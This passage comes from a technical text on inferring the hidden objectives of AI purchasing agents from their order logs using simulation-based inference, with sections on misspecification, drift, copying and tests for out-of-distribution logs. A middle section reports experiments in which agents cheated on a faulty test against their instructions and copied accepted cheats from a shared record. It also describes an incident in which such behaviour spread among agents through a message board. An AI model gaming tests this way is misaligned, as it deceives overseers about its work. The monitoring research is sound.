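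Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, report that neural networks often fail to give reliable uncertainty estimates in such cases. They propose a prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training data, so that uncertainty grows for inputs far from the training data. For the purchasing agent, a wider interval would better reflect the uncertainty at a gap of 6, but it wouldn't recover the information that the orders contain about w.

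Reweighting can't correct for an unseen task, because the network hasn't learned how choices in that task depend on the weight. If the training simulations only have gaps between 0 and 3, for example, no reweighting of them will produce one with a gap of 6. Reweighting can correct for a prior shift because the network has already learned how to infer the weight from logs, so the analyst only has to change the prior probability of each weight.

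The analyst has to simulate the new task and train the network on it. This is easy for larger gaps, because the utility formula already covers them. It is harder if suppliers start offering bundles of parts or the agent starts negotiating prices, because the analyst would first have to decide how an agent with a given commission weight would behave in those tasks. The old logs may provide little evidence about that.

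## Calibration when the agent decides differently from the simulated one

In the previous section, the simulated agents and the deployed agent used the same rule to turn weights into choices, even when their weights or menus differed. If the deployed agent uses a different rule, this simulation gap can cause two separate errors. The exact posterior under the assumed model may concentrate on the wrong weight, because the model is wrong. The network may also fail to return that posterior, because the log is unlike anything in its training data.

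With MCMC, the wrong model is the only source of error, because a converged chain returns the assumed model's posterior for any log. Kühmichel and colleagues explain that under a severe simulation gap, a network's output may not correspond to any valid Bayesian update, so its stated uncertainty has no clear meaning.

### A wrong model with an accurate network

Suppose an agent with a commission weight of w = 2 follows the logit rule in 80% of its orders. In the other 20% it picks a supplier at random, perhaps because the tool that fetches the offers sometimes returns garbled text. At a commission gap of 1, the logit rule alone would give the commission-paying supplier 88.1% of orders. The agent actually gives it

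0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.805.

A pure logit model fits a share of 80.5% with w = 1.42, although the true weight is 2. More data narrow the intervals around this wrong value. With 100 orders and a flat prior, the standard error is about 0.25, and about 40% of the 95% intervals contain the true weight. With 1,000 orders, the standard error is 0.08, a typical interval runs from 1.26 to 1.57, and almost no interval contains the true weight.

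A count of 805 out of 1,000 is common in the training simulations, so the network can return the exact posterior for it. The error therefore does not come from the network, and a calibration test on simulated logs would not detect it.

The size of the error depends on the menus:

| Commission gap | Share under the logit rule alone | Share with 20% random choices | Weight that a pure logit model infers |
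|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 1.55 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 90.0% | 0.55 |

The agent's share cannot exceed 90%, because half of its random choices go to the other supplier. A logit agent with a large weight would almost never turn down a supplier with an advantage of 4, so under the model each refusal is strong evidence of a small weight.

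The ratios between inferred weights can also be wrong. Suppose the agent gives a point of quality the same weight as a point of commission. In some orders the suppliers differ only in commission, by 0.5 points, and in others only in quality, by 2 points. The inferred weights are 1.55 for commission and 1.02 for quality, so commission looks about 50% more important. Expressing the weights as amounts of money removes the noise scale but not this error.

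### A network that departs from the exact posterior

Suppose the log has 1,000 orders, half at a gap of 1 and half at a gap of 4. The agent gives the commission-paying supplier 80.5% of the orders at a gap of 1 and 90.0% of those at a gap of 4. No logit agent behaves like this. The best fit is w = 0.67, which predicts 66% and 94%. The exact posterior is centred there, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and MCMC would return that posterior.

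The simulator would practically never produce such a log, so the network might return 0.67, 1.4 or something else, with an interval of any width. An analyst who has the likelihood could remove the network's error by running MCMC on the log, but would still estimate 0.67 for an agent whose weight is 2.

Schmitt and colleagues measured how far a network's estimate can be from the exact posterior, using the drift-diffusion model of how people choose between two answers. In this model, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, and a fixed delay accounts for everything else that takes time, such as pressing a button. The five parameters are a build-up speed and a threshold for each of two experimental conditions, plus the delay.

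The network was trained on clean simulations and then tested on datasets in which 10% of the reaction times were contaminated. Some contaminants were very fast, like guesses, and others very slow, as when a person's mind wanders. For each of 100 datasets per condition, 4,000 draws from the network were compared with 4,000 from MCMC using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical.

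| Contamination | Median distance between network and MCMC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.56 |
| 10% fast responses | 2.66 | 1.44 to 3.40 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 10% fast and slow combined | 1.90 | 0.83 to 3.18 |

Both methods assumed the same uncontaminated model, so these distances don't include the error from using the wrong model or show which method came closer to the true parameters. Fast responses may have done more damage because the model can't produce a response time shorter than the fixed delay, so a single very fast guess forces the exact posterior towards a short delay that contradicts the rest of the data.

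In theory, a flexible enough network with unlimited training would return the exact posterior even for contaminated data, as long as the simulator could produce such data. Schmitt and colleagues point out that a network with finite training learns mostly from typical datasets, and that errors on very unusual ones barely affect the loss. Simulating more logs from the same model is therefore an inefficient way to reduce those errors.

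### Which wrong choice rules are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed choice rule do little damage. They suppose that the analyst has unlimited data and finds a reward that exactly reproduces the agent's choice probabilities under the assumed rule. They ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

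| Assumed rule | Actual rules that leave the best policies correct | Actual rules that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, with later choices valued as if they were optimal | Any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | The same rule with a different noise scale |
| Logit, with later choices valued as noisy too | No simple description | The same rule with a different noise scale |
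| Always optimal | None | None |

The agent that chooses at random in 20% of its orders still picks the better supplier most often, so the inferred weight has the right sign. If the gap between the suppliers is the same in every order, the random choices look exactly like a larger noise scale. When the menus vary, a larger noise scale no longer matches them exactly, and the inferred reward can rank policies wrongly, as with commission and quality above. An agent that usually takes the top offer in the list doesn't meet even the weaker standard, because its most likely choice is often not the best one.

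These guarantees apply only when the assumed rule can reproduce the agent's behaviour. It easily can if every action in every state can have its own reward, but a utility formula with a few weights often can't, as with the shares of 80.5% and 90.0%.

### Small errors in the discount factor

A wrong noise scale is harmless by both standards, but Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead the analyst to infer a reward with the wrong best policies under nearly any natural choice rule. They presumed that nearly correct values would at least give a similar ranking of policies.

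Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that small errors in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small either error is, for some true rewards the inferred reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, and so no more informative than an unrelated reward.

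The purchasing agent example shows how a small error can grow. Suppose the other supplier charges more now but pays a rebate next week, whatever the agent orders that week. The higher price lowers the agent's utility by 18, and the rebate raises it by 20 before discounting. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, the two cancel, because 0.9 × 20 = 18. At w = 1 and a gap of 1, the commission-paying supplier therefore still gets 73% of orders.

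An analyst who knows both amounts but assumes β = 0.95 will think the rebate gives the other supplier an advantage of 1. To explain the 73%, the analyst has to infer w = 2. If the analyst assumed β = 0.85 instead, they would infer w = 0 and conclude that the agent ignores commissions.

The error in w is 20 times the error in β because the delayed rebate is worth 20. If it were worth 1, the same error in β would change w by only 0.05. Skalse and Abate likewise stress that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards can break the guarantee. An analyst may avoid the problem by ruling out such rewards in advance, as long as the true reward isn't among them.

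The six-parameter estimator designed earlier varies the discount factor β instead of fixing it. In the rebate example, its posterior for w would spread over all the values that different β values imply. The interval would be much wider, but it would no longer depend on a guess about β.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, under any rule in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the reward, two agents can behave almost identically and have opposite objectives. This is less worrying when the model has only a commission weight. Agents with w = 0.01 and w = −0.01 have opposite objectives, but the commission has little effect on either agent. Their choices differ by half a percentage point, and a posterior concentrated near zero would reflect this small effect. With delayed rewards, agents that behave similarly can have objectives that differ more, because large immediate and future rewards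 may cancel out.

### Agents that are still learning

The logit rule assumes that the agent already knows what each option is worth to it. A purchasing agent that keeps notes on past orders may take weeks to learn this. Suppose an agent with w = 1 splits its first 50 orders evenly while it learns how the commissions work, and then follows the logit rule. After 100 orders, the commission-paying supplier has about 62% of them, and a pure logit fit gives w = 0.47. After 1,000 orders, the fit gives 0.94, within one standard error of the true value. Unlike the error from random choices, this error shrinks as the log grows, and the analyst can also reduce it by dropping the earliest orders.

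Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. If a learner's behaviour converges to the logit rule fast enough and the analyst knows the noise scale, the analyst can recover the learner's rewards, up to a constant, from the frequencies of its past choices.

They also study no-regret learners, which satisfy a weaker condition. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done by following the best single strategy from the start. A no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks to zero over time, however it learns. An analyst can find out from such a learner which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. An agent that values the commission slightly and one that values it highly may both end up sending nearly every order to the supplier that pays it.

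Varying prices can still limit the weight. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used this idea to infer how much advertisers value a click from their bids in search auctions. Earlier methods assumed every bid was the best response to the other bidders. Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that an advertiser's average regret was at most some small number ε. This gave them a set of pairs of value per click and regret that are consistent with the bids, which they call the rationalizable set.

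For the purchasing agent, the equivalent of a bid is the highest premium it will pay to order from the commission-paying supplier. Suppose that supplier charges 1% more than its competitor in half of the weeks and 3% more in the rest, always with a commission gap of 1. The agent pays the 1% premium 95% of the time and the 3% premium 5% of the time. Let w be the extra price, in percent, that a point of commission is worth to the agent. Its average utility per order, compared with always using the cheaper supplier, is

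0.5 × [0.95(w − 1) + 0.05(w − 3)] = 0.5w − 0.55.

The agent would have received 0 by never paying a premium, w − 2 by always paying, and 0.5w − 0.5 by paying only the 1% premium. If its regret is at most 0.05, w must be between 1 and 3. If its regret is at most 0.1, w must be between 0.9 and 3.1.

The logit rule gives w = 2 for the same choices, with an interval that keeps shrinking as the log grows, while the low-regret range does not. All the extra precision comes from assuming that the agent's mistakes follow the logit formula, with errors equally likely at equal distances above and below its true weight.

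When Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to auction data from Microsoft, they found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated value. Each advertiser had almost no regret on some listings, so the usual best-response assumption would have been reasonable for those listings. Regret was substantially higher on most listings, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them. Nobody observed the advertisers' true values, so the data can't show whether the estimates were right.

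Later work provides some indirect support. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), Nisan and Noti obtained point estimates in 2017 by treating values with lower regret as more likely. Their predictions beat those of classical models on data from experiments with people. In 2021, Noti and Syrgkanis outperformed classical econometric methods at predicting how bidders in online ad auctions would react to changes, such as a change in supply.

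Using the low-regret assumption in NPE isn't straightforward, because a simulator has to produce specific choices. The analyst must therefore pick a particular learning algorithm, which Nekipelov and colleagues avoid doing. A reasonable compromise is to simulate several algorithms with different learning speeds and treat the choice of algorithm as a nuisance parameter.

### Model updates partway through a log

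An agent's weights can also change abruptly when its developer updates the model. Suppose an update halfway through a log of 1,000 orders changes w from 2 to 0. At a gap of 1, the commission-paying supplier gets 88% of orders before the update and 50% after it, or 69% overall. A pure logit fit gives w = 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.94. This interval excludes the old weight, the new weight and their average of 1.

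If the log records the model version, the analyst can split it by version. If it doesn't, the simulator can draw an update date at random, with separate weights before and after. The network then also needs the date of each order, because a summary network that ignores the sequence of entries, such as a deep set without dates, can't distinguish an agent that changed halfway from one that chose the commission-paying supplier 69% of the time throughout.

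*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes algorithms that track a utility function as it changes. They need noisy measurements of the function's slope at the points the agent tries, which a purchasing log doesn't contain.

The same work explains a test, based on Sydney Afriat's theorem, of whether any fixed utility function could account for a set of purchases. Suppose an agent buys bundle X for $100 in a week when bundle Y costs $90. Later it buys Y for $100 when X costs $90. If the agent always prefers more to less, no fixed utility function explains both purchases. An agent whose objective changed between the two weeks could behave this way, but so could one that sometimes chooses at random. Krishnamurthy therefore also covers a statistical version of the test for noisy data.

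### Agents that copy one another

A firm with fifty purchasing agents may let them read a shared record of past orders. If agents copy orders from it, their choices are not independent even once the weights and menus are known, as the estimators described so far require.

Suppose all fifty agents have w = 1 and place one order a week at a gap of 1. Each week, one agent orders first, and each of the others copies it with probability one half and otherwise chooses independently. The commission-paying supplier still gets 73% of orders on average, so the estimate of w is centred close to 1. But after 20 weeks, the 1,000 orders contain about as much information as 73 independent ones. The true standard error is 0.26, compared with 0.07 if the orders were independent, and the nominal 95% intervals contain the true weight about 40% of the time. Adding more agents would hardly help, because about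 half of them would copy the same first order each week.

Copying can also change what agents choose on average. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. One experiment varied how many accepted cheats by teammates appeared in a shared record. With none in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, as did 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents. A single accepted cheat raised these shares to 96%, 58% and 86%. The increases range from 1.9 to 4.1 in log-odds, compared with 1 for the whole commission in the running example.

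The models' weights and the rule against cheating were the same in every condition, but an analyst who didn't know what was in the shared record would infer very different objectives from the two sets of choices. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read one added line in the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A purchasing log should therefore include the earlier orders an agent could see and whether anyone had approved them.

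How strongly agents copy each other varies too much for an analyst to assume a fixed amount. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission was marked as accepted. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

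If the log shows what each agent could see, the analyst can add a column for how many of the visible orders went to the commission-paying supplier. The agents' choices may again be independent given that column, and the simulator can include a weight for following the others. If the log doesn't show what each agent could see, the analyst has to simulate whole teams with varying amounts of copying, and the intervals will be much wider.

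Even a complete log may not show whether agents copied each other or were already inclined to make the same choices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes this problem in a real incident, where bad behaviour seemed to spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread. Vaid could measure the effect of copying because the experiments controlled what the agents saw. The manufacturer could do the same by choosing at random which of its agents can read the shared record.

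## Detecting that logs fall outside the training simulations

An analyst can check whether a deployed agent's log resembles the simulated logs used to train the estimator. If it doesn't, the network is extrapolating and its interval may be meaningless. The analyst can't measure how often the estimator's intervals contain the agent's true weights, because nobody knows those weights.

### The maximum mean discrepancy test

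Schmitt and colleagues compare logs after the summary network has reduced them to a short list of numbers. Their test has three steps:

1. During training, add a term to the loss that pushes the summaries of simulated logs towards independent standard normal distributions.
2. Compute the summaries of the deployment logs, and measure how far their distribution is from that of simulated logs.
3. Simulate a fresh set of logs, as many as there are deployment logs, and measure the same distance for them. Repeat this many times. Raise an alarm if the deployment logs' distance is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

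In theory, the extra term in step 1 rearranges the summaries without losing information. It didn't noticeably harm the estimates in the experiments.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, which is a similarity score that is highest for two identical summaries and falls towards zero as they move apart. The squared distance is

MMD² = average similarity between real logs + average similarity between simulated logs − 2 × average similarity between a real and a simulated log.

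If the real and simulated logs come from the same process, the three averages are equal and the result is zero, apart from sampling error. With the Gaussian kernels that Schmitt and colleagues use, the exact MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the network produces a single summary z, and the similarity between summaries a and b is exp(−(a − b)²/2). For one deployment log compared with a very large number of simulated ones,

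MMD² = 1.58 − 1.41 exp(−z²/4).

This is 0.16 at z = 0 and 1.55 at z = 4. The threshold is 1.04 because only 5% of simulated logs exceed it. A log exceeds it when its summary is beyond ±1.96.

The test is much more sensitive when it covers several logs at once. Suppose the log summaries of a firm's fifty purchasing agents average 1 instead of 0, with the usual spread. A test of a single log would have only a 17% chance of flagging it, but the fifty logs together would have an MMD² of about 0.19, compared with about 0.01 for fifty simulated logs.

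### Cells, epidemics and handwritten digits

The test also works with hand-made summaries. In a model of tumour growth, Schmitt and colleagues used four: the numbers of cancer cells and of stromal (connective tissue) cells, and the mean and maximum distance from a stromal cell to the nearest cancer cell. They simulated tumours in which some cancer cells had died; the training simulations did not include cell death. The MMD rose with the rate of cell death, and at a rate of 75% the test detected the difference practically every time.

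Their epidemic experiment used a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany, with 192 learned summaries. They removed one part of the model at a time, generated data from what was left, and measured how often the test raised an alarm:

| Part removed | One series | Two series | Five series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | About 100% |
| How infections are observed | 78.9% | 80.4% | About 100% |
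| "Carrier" stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | About 100% |

The single-series figures are probably rough, because the published distances are larger for the second row than for the first, which should make that change easier to detect, not harder.

For the real German data, the MMD was well below the threshold, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period. This conclusion seems too strong, because the German data are a single series, and with one series the test failed to detect the absence of a carrier stage 37% of the time.

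In the image experiment, the simulator was a network that draws handwritten digits, and the task was to infer 20 numbers describing a digit's style. The estimator trained only on the digits 0 to 4, in a narrow range of styles. One version received just the image, and another also received the digit's label. The table gives some of the results, with error measured against the true style.

| Test images | MMD, image only | Error, image only | MMD, digit supplied | Error, digit supplied |
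|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4, familiar styles | 0.020 | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.124 |
| 0 to 4, extreme styles | 1.592 | 0.418 | 0.165 | 0.896 |
| 6 | 3.485 | 0.973 | 2.248 | 1.223 |
| 9 | 5.702 | 0.745 | 2.470 | 0.693 |

Both the MMD and the error rose for every kind of unfamiliar image, and contaminated reaction times also raised the MMD in the previous section's experiment. But a larger MMD didn't always mean a larger error. With the image only, the 9 had the largest MMD of the five new digits and the smallest error. With the digit supplied, extreme styles had a far smaller MMD than the 9 but a larger error. An analyst can therefore use the MMD as a warning, but not as an estimate of how wrong the weights are.

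### Simpler tests for single logs

*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) tests each log separately with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between the log's summaries and the training average, adjusted for how much the summaries vary and how they correlate. The test flags a log if its distance is larger than that of 95% of the training logs. With eight independent standard normal summaries, the threshold is about 3.9. A log with all eight summaries at 1.5 would exceed it, although no single summary is unusual.

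By design, the test also flags 5% of logs that come from the simulator. A firm with 600 logs a year would get about 30 false alarms even if its simulator were perfect. Li and colleagues accept this because flagged logs only go on to a slower check. They also warn that a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean a better posterior.

Another approach is to train a second network to estimate how probable a dataset is under the simulator, averaged over the prior. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026) does this for models of infectious disease. Its p-value is the share of simulated datasets that the network rates as less probable than the real one. The paper treats a p-value below 0.05 as a warning, but the p-value is not the probability that the simulator is wrong. The paper also tests whether a classifier can distinguish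 data generated by the second network from the simulator's data. If the classifier can, the p-value is unreliable.

Deistler and colleagues note that an analyst can run this kind of test before training any estimator. The open-source toolbox sbi covers both approaches in its guide *How to detect model misspecification*. Its probability test is mainly for simulators with few outputs, and its MMD test for those with many.

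### Comparing a neural network with a tree model

For their pretrained consumer search estimator, Wei and Jiang also train a second model, either a random forest or boosted trees, on the same simulations. The software warns the user if this model's estimates for a dataset differ substantially from the neural network's. Tree methods split the training data into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predict from the group averages. The trees and the neural network should give similar estimates where there are plenty of training examples. Outside that region they tend to diverge, because a tree's predictions level off while a neural network's usually keep changing.

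The comparison has the advantage of covering all the data patterns together. Wei and Jiang note that each pattern can be typical by itself while the combination contradicts a relationship that holds throughout the training data. For example, the previous section described an agent that has w = 2 but chooses at random in 20% of its orders. Some simulated agents match its share of orders at a gap of 1, and others match its share at a gap of 4, but practically none match both.

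However, the warning depends on how the two models extrapolate. In the earlier example of an agent that faced a gap of 6 when the training gaps stopped at 3, the trees would estimate a weight of about 0.33 instead of 0.17. If the neural network extrapolated correctly, the two estimates would differ and the user would get a warning even though the network's estimate was good. If the network levelled off as the trees do, both would give the same wrong estimate and the user would get no warning.

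Wei and Jiang don't say how large a difference counts as substantial or how often the warning detects unsuitable datasets. An analyst could set the threshold as in the other tests, by measuring the difference on fresh simulations and taking the 95th percentile.

### Posterior predictive checks

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws weights from the network's posterior for the real log, simulates a new log with each, and checks whether the real log is typical of the simulated ones. The previous section's log has 1,000 orders, half at a gap of 1 and half at a gap of 4, from the agent that sometimes chooses at random. Weights drawn from the exact posterior, which is centred on 0.67, would give the commission-paying supplier about 66% of orders at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 4. The real shares are 80.5% and 90.0%, so the log correctly fails the check.

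But a failed check doesn't show what went wrong. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) calls these checks mixed tests because either a wrong simulator or a badly trained network can make them fail. If the network returned the wrong weight, the simulated shares would differ from the real ones even if the simulator were right, and the analyst might waste time revising the simulator. When a likelihood is available, the analyst can repeat the check with a posterior from MCMC, and if the check still fails, the simulator is the problem.

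A bad posterior can also make a bad simulator hard to detect. If the network returned its prior, a standard normal distribution, 95% of the simulated agents would have expected shares between 12% and 88% at a gap of 1, and between almost 0% and almost 100% at a gap of 4. Both real shares are inside these ranges, so an analyst who checked each share separately would see nothing wrong.

Schmitt and colleagues argue that posteriors from a wrong model can look legitimate, so any check based on them measures the model's faults only indirectly. The MMD test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the posterior, but it does depend on the summaries.

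### Too few summaries

In a Gaussian experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, the number of summaries affected which changes the network detected. Each dataset had 100 observations of two quantities, and the task was to estimate their means, for which the two sample averages are enough. A network with two summaries detected changes in the prior, but the MMD didn't rise when the researchers changed the variance of the observations or replaced some observations with noise from another distribution. A network with four summaries detected all of these changes.

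When the noise or variance changed, the richer network's estimates also moved further from the exact posterior mean, while the network with two summaries was not much affected. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using more summaries when detecting problems is the priority, and fewer when robust estimates are. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering (2025)* describes a similar trade-off in cosmology between how informative a summary is and how robust it is.

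The purchasing agent shows why the trade-off arises. In the logit model with known gaps, the sum of the gaps over all orders that went to the commission-paying supplier contains all the information in the log about w. For the agent that sometimes chooses at random, this sum is about 2,200, which is also the average for a pure logit agent with w = 0.67. If a network used only this sum as its summary, the log would look ordinary and the network could return the exact posterior around 0.67. A network that summarised the two gaps separately would receive a combination that was absent from its training simulations. The test could then flag the log, but the estimate could be anything.

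The first network's error is smaller, but still large relative to the agent's true weight of 2. The analyst can use both networks, one with a few summaries to estimate the weights and another with more summaries to check whether the logs fall outside the training simulations.

Extra summaries help only if they record the feature that changed. Schmitt and colleagues give a minimal example with two measurements of the same quantity. The simulator gives both a variance of 2, but in reality one has a variance of 1 and the other 3. The average of the two measurements has the same distribution in both cases, so a test based on it can't detect the difference, however many datasets the analyst collects.

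### Logs that look ordinary to every test

Some changes can't be detected from the log. If every order has a gap of 1, the agent that sometimes chooses at random produces each possible log with the same probability as an ordinary logit agent with w = 1.42. No summary, second model or predictive check can distinguish the two, however long the log is.

Different menus help distinguish the two agents, because the agents respond differently to a change in the gap. With 500 orders at a gap of 1 and 500 at a gap of 2, separate logit fits would give weights of about 1.42 and 1.02, a difference of three standard errors. With gaps of 1 and 4, the difference would be about seven standard errors. A manufacturer that wants its alarms to work should therefore vary the offers deliberately.

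Varying the commission wouldn't expose every kind of agent missing from the simulator. In the earlier reliability example, an agent that values commissions and one that believes they signal reliability make the same choices at every commission gap. If the simulator includes only the first kind, the second kind's log will still resemble the simulated logs.

### What a monitor can conclude

An alarm means the simulator would rarely produce such a log. The agent may follow a different decision rule, face unfamiliar menus or copy other agents. It may also fit the model perfectly but have an unusually large weight, or the alarm may be due to chance. An alarm does not show that the agent's objective is harmful. The sensible response is to stop relying on the network's interval for that log and look for the cause.

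An analyst can look for the cause by testing for specific changes. *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference (2025)* develops a framework for running many tests, each for a particular distortion of the simulator, and applies it to a real gravitational-wave signal. For the purchasing agent, the distortions could include random choices, a model update halfway through the log, and copying. An analyst who ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Chatha and colleagues recommend a correction when testing many models on one dataset. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, would lower the level to 0.25% for each of the 20 tests. Even with this correction, the tests would find only the kinds of distortion the analyst had thought of.

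How far an alarm can be trusted depends on how many logs come from agents that don't fit the simulator. Suppose 60 of a firm's 600 logs do, and the test detects 63% of them, as it did for the missing carrier stage with a single series. The test would then raise about 38 correct alarms and 27 false ones. About 4% of the logs without an alarm would still come from agents that don't fit, down from 10% of all logs before the test. If those agents' logs looked exactly like simulated ones, the test would flag them no more often than the others, and they would still make up 10% of the logs without an alarm.

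Unflagged logs don't necessarily have better intervals than flagged ones, either. In the earlier example of a prior shift, the analyst trained the network on weights centred on 0, but the deployed agents' weights centred on 3. A test on single logs would flag about three-quarters of those agents. Yet with an exact network, the 95% intervals would contain the true weight 73% of the time for both flagged and unflagged logs, because the shift moves the correct posterior by the same amount for every log. A high rate of flags is therefore a reason to doubt all the intervals, including those for unflagged logs.

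The absence of an alarm is better evidence for predictions about similar orders than for the fitted weights. If all the orders have a gap of 1 and no test raises an alarm, the manufacturer can reasonably expect the commission-paying supplier to keep getting about 80% of orders at that gap. But the fitted weight of 1.42 implies that the supplier would get 99.7% of orders at a gap of 4, whereas the agent that sometimes chooses at random would give it only 90%.

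## Correcting the estimates after a shift

An alarm shows that a log is unusual, but not what the right estimate is. To correct the estimate, the analyst needs information that was missing from the original training: a better simulator, a likelihood, real agents with known weights, or at least a collection of real logs. Without any of these, the analyst can only widen the interval.

Two earlier examples help compare the remedies. In the first, an agent with w = 2 chooses at random in 20% of its orders. A pure logit model fitted to 500 orders at a gap of 1 and 500 at a gap of 4 gives w = 0.67. In the second, a firm has fifty agents whose weights centre on 3, but the network was trained on weights centred on 0, so its estimates average 2.4.

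### A better simulator

If the analyst has worked out what is wrong, they can add it to the simulator. For the first agent, the new simulator would draw a rate of random choices for each log. The best fit to the same 1,000 orders is then w = 2 with a standard error of about 0.24, compared with w = 0.67 and a standard error of 0.04 before. The standard error is much larger because refusals at a gap of 4 are now mostly evidence about the rate of random choices rather than about w.

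The analyst can train a new network if the simulator is fast, but adapting the old one may be better if it is slow. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) compares four ways of adapting a network. Each updates a trained network in rounds, as in sequential NPE, using a limited number of simulations from the new simulator.

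In their first experiment, traders in an asset market switch between forecasting rules according to the logit choice rule. The researchers halved how sharply the traders respond to differences in performance, which is the same as doubling the noise scale. In the second experiment, the simulator stayed the same and only the observed price series changed. Both models have a likelihood, so the researchers could compute reference posteriors with MCMC. The table gives the median distance from the reference over 20 repeats, using two measures. The Wasserstein distance is how far draws from one distribution have to move to match the other.

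| What the adaptation changes | Traders, Wasserstein | Traders, squared MMD | Prices, Wasserstein | Prices, squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the network's weights | 0.136 | 0.520 | 0.222 | 0.072 |
| Low-rank corrections to the weights | 0.294 | 0.654 | 0.283 | 0.105 |
| A few directions, chosen again each round | 0.184 | 0.513 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| A few directions, chosen once | 0.179 | 0.491 | 0.217 | 0.060 |

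No strategy was consistently the most accurate, but the low-rank corrections had the largest median error in every column. In the trader model, even the better strategies gave posteriors that were too broad and too low for two of the four parameters.

The method can't help an analyst who doesn't know what changed, because it needs a simulator of the new situation. The old and new tasks must also have the same parameters and data format, so the adapted network could average over the rate of random choices but couldn't start estimating it. Like sequential NPE, the adaptation has to be repeated for each log.

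### A likelihood

When the model has a likelihood, the analyst can check and repair the network's output for each log. Li and colleagues do this for logs that fail their test for unusual summaries. They first reweight the network's draws by importance sampling, which becomes unreliable if a few draws have most of the weight. To detect this, they fit a curve to the largest weights and estimate k̂, which is higher when extreme weights are more common. They accept the result if k̂ is at most 0.7.

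If a network returns a normal density with the right centre but a standard deviation only r times the correct one, k̂ should be about 1 − r². At r = 0.6 this is 0.64, which is low enough for reweighting to repair the posterior. At r = 0.5 it is 0.75, which is too high, so MCMC is run on the log instead. Li and colleagues start the chains from the network's draws, which usually saves time because the chains begin closer to the posterior.

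This procedure removes only the network's error, so the first agent's estimate would still be 0.67. An analyst who suspected that some choices were random could account for them in the likelihood and get an estimate near 2 without training a new network.

Semi-amortised methods use a network for only part of the model. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) divides the parameters into blocks and trains networks for the blocks that take a lot of computation to update. A Markov chain then alternates between draws from these networks and conventional updates of the other blocks.

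This would suit the firm with fifty agents. The network would draw each agent's weight, given that agent's log and the current values of the population's mean and spread. A standard formula would then update the mean and spread from the fifty weights. In the second example, the analyst could estimate the population mean from the logs with a standard error of about 0.16. The analyst would then have learned the correct prior, and average coverage would return to about 95%. The network would need training on populations with means as high as 3.

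Stevenson and colleagues tested the method on the mathematics scores of 256,416 pupils in 10,820 schools, using a model with 21,757 parameters. A classifier used to distinguish the method's draws from an exact sampler's was right 50.8% of the time for the population parameters, barely better than guessing, but 76.4% of the time for all parameters together, so some error remained. The exact sampler was ten times faster because this model has simple formulas for every update. On a model of bicycle hire without such formulas, the semi-amortised method was more than three times as efficient as standard MCMC on the larger datasets.

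The chain accepts every draw from the network, so nothing corrects the network's errors. Stevenson and colleagues prove that these errors can be tiny on average over the true posterior and still ruin the result if the chain gets stuck at rare values where the network is wrong. The method also can't correct a wrong choice rule, since the network learned from simulations that used that rule.

### Real cases with known parameters

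Sometimes the analyst doesn't know what is wrong with the simulator but has a few real cases in which the true parameters are known. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, use such a calibration set in a method called RoPE:

1. Train an NPE network on simulations as usual.
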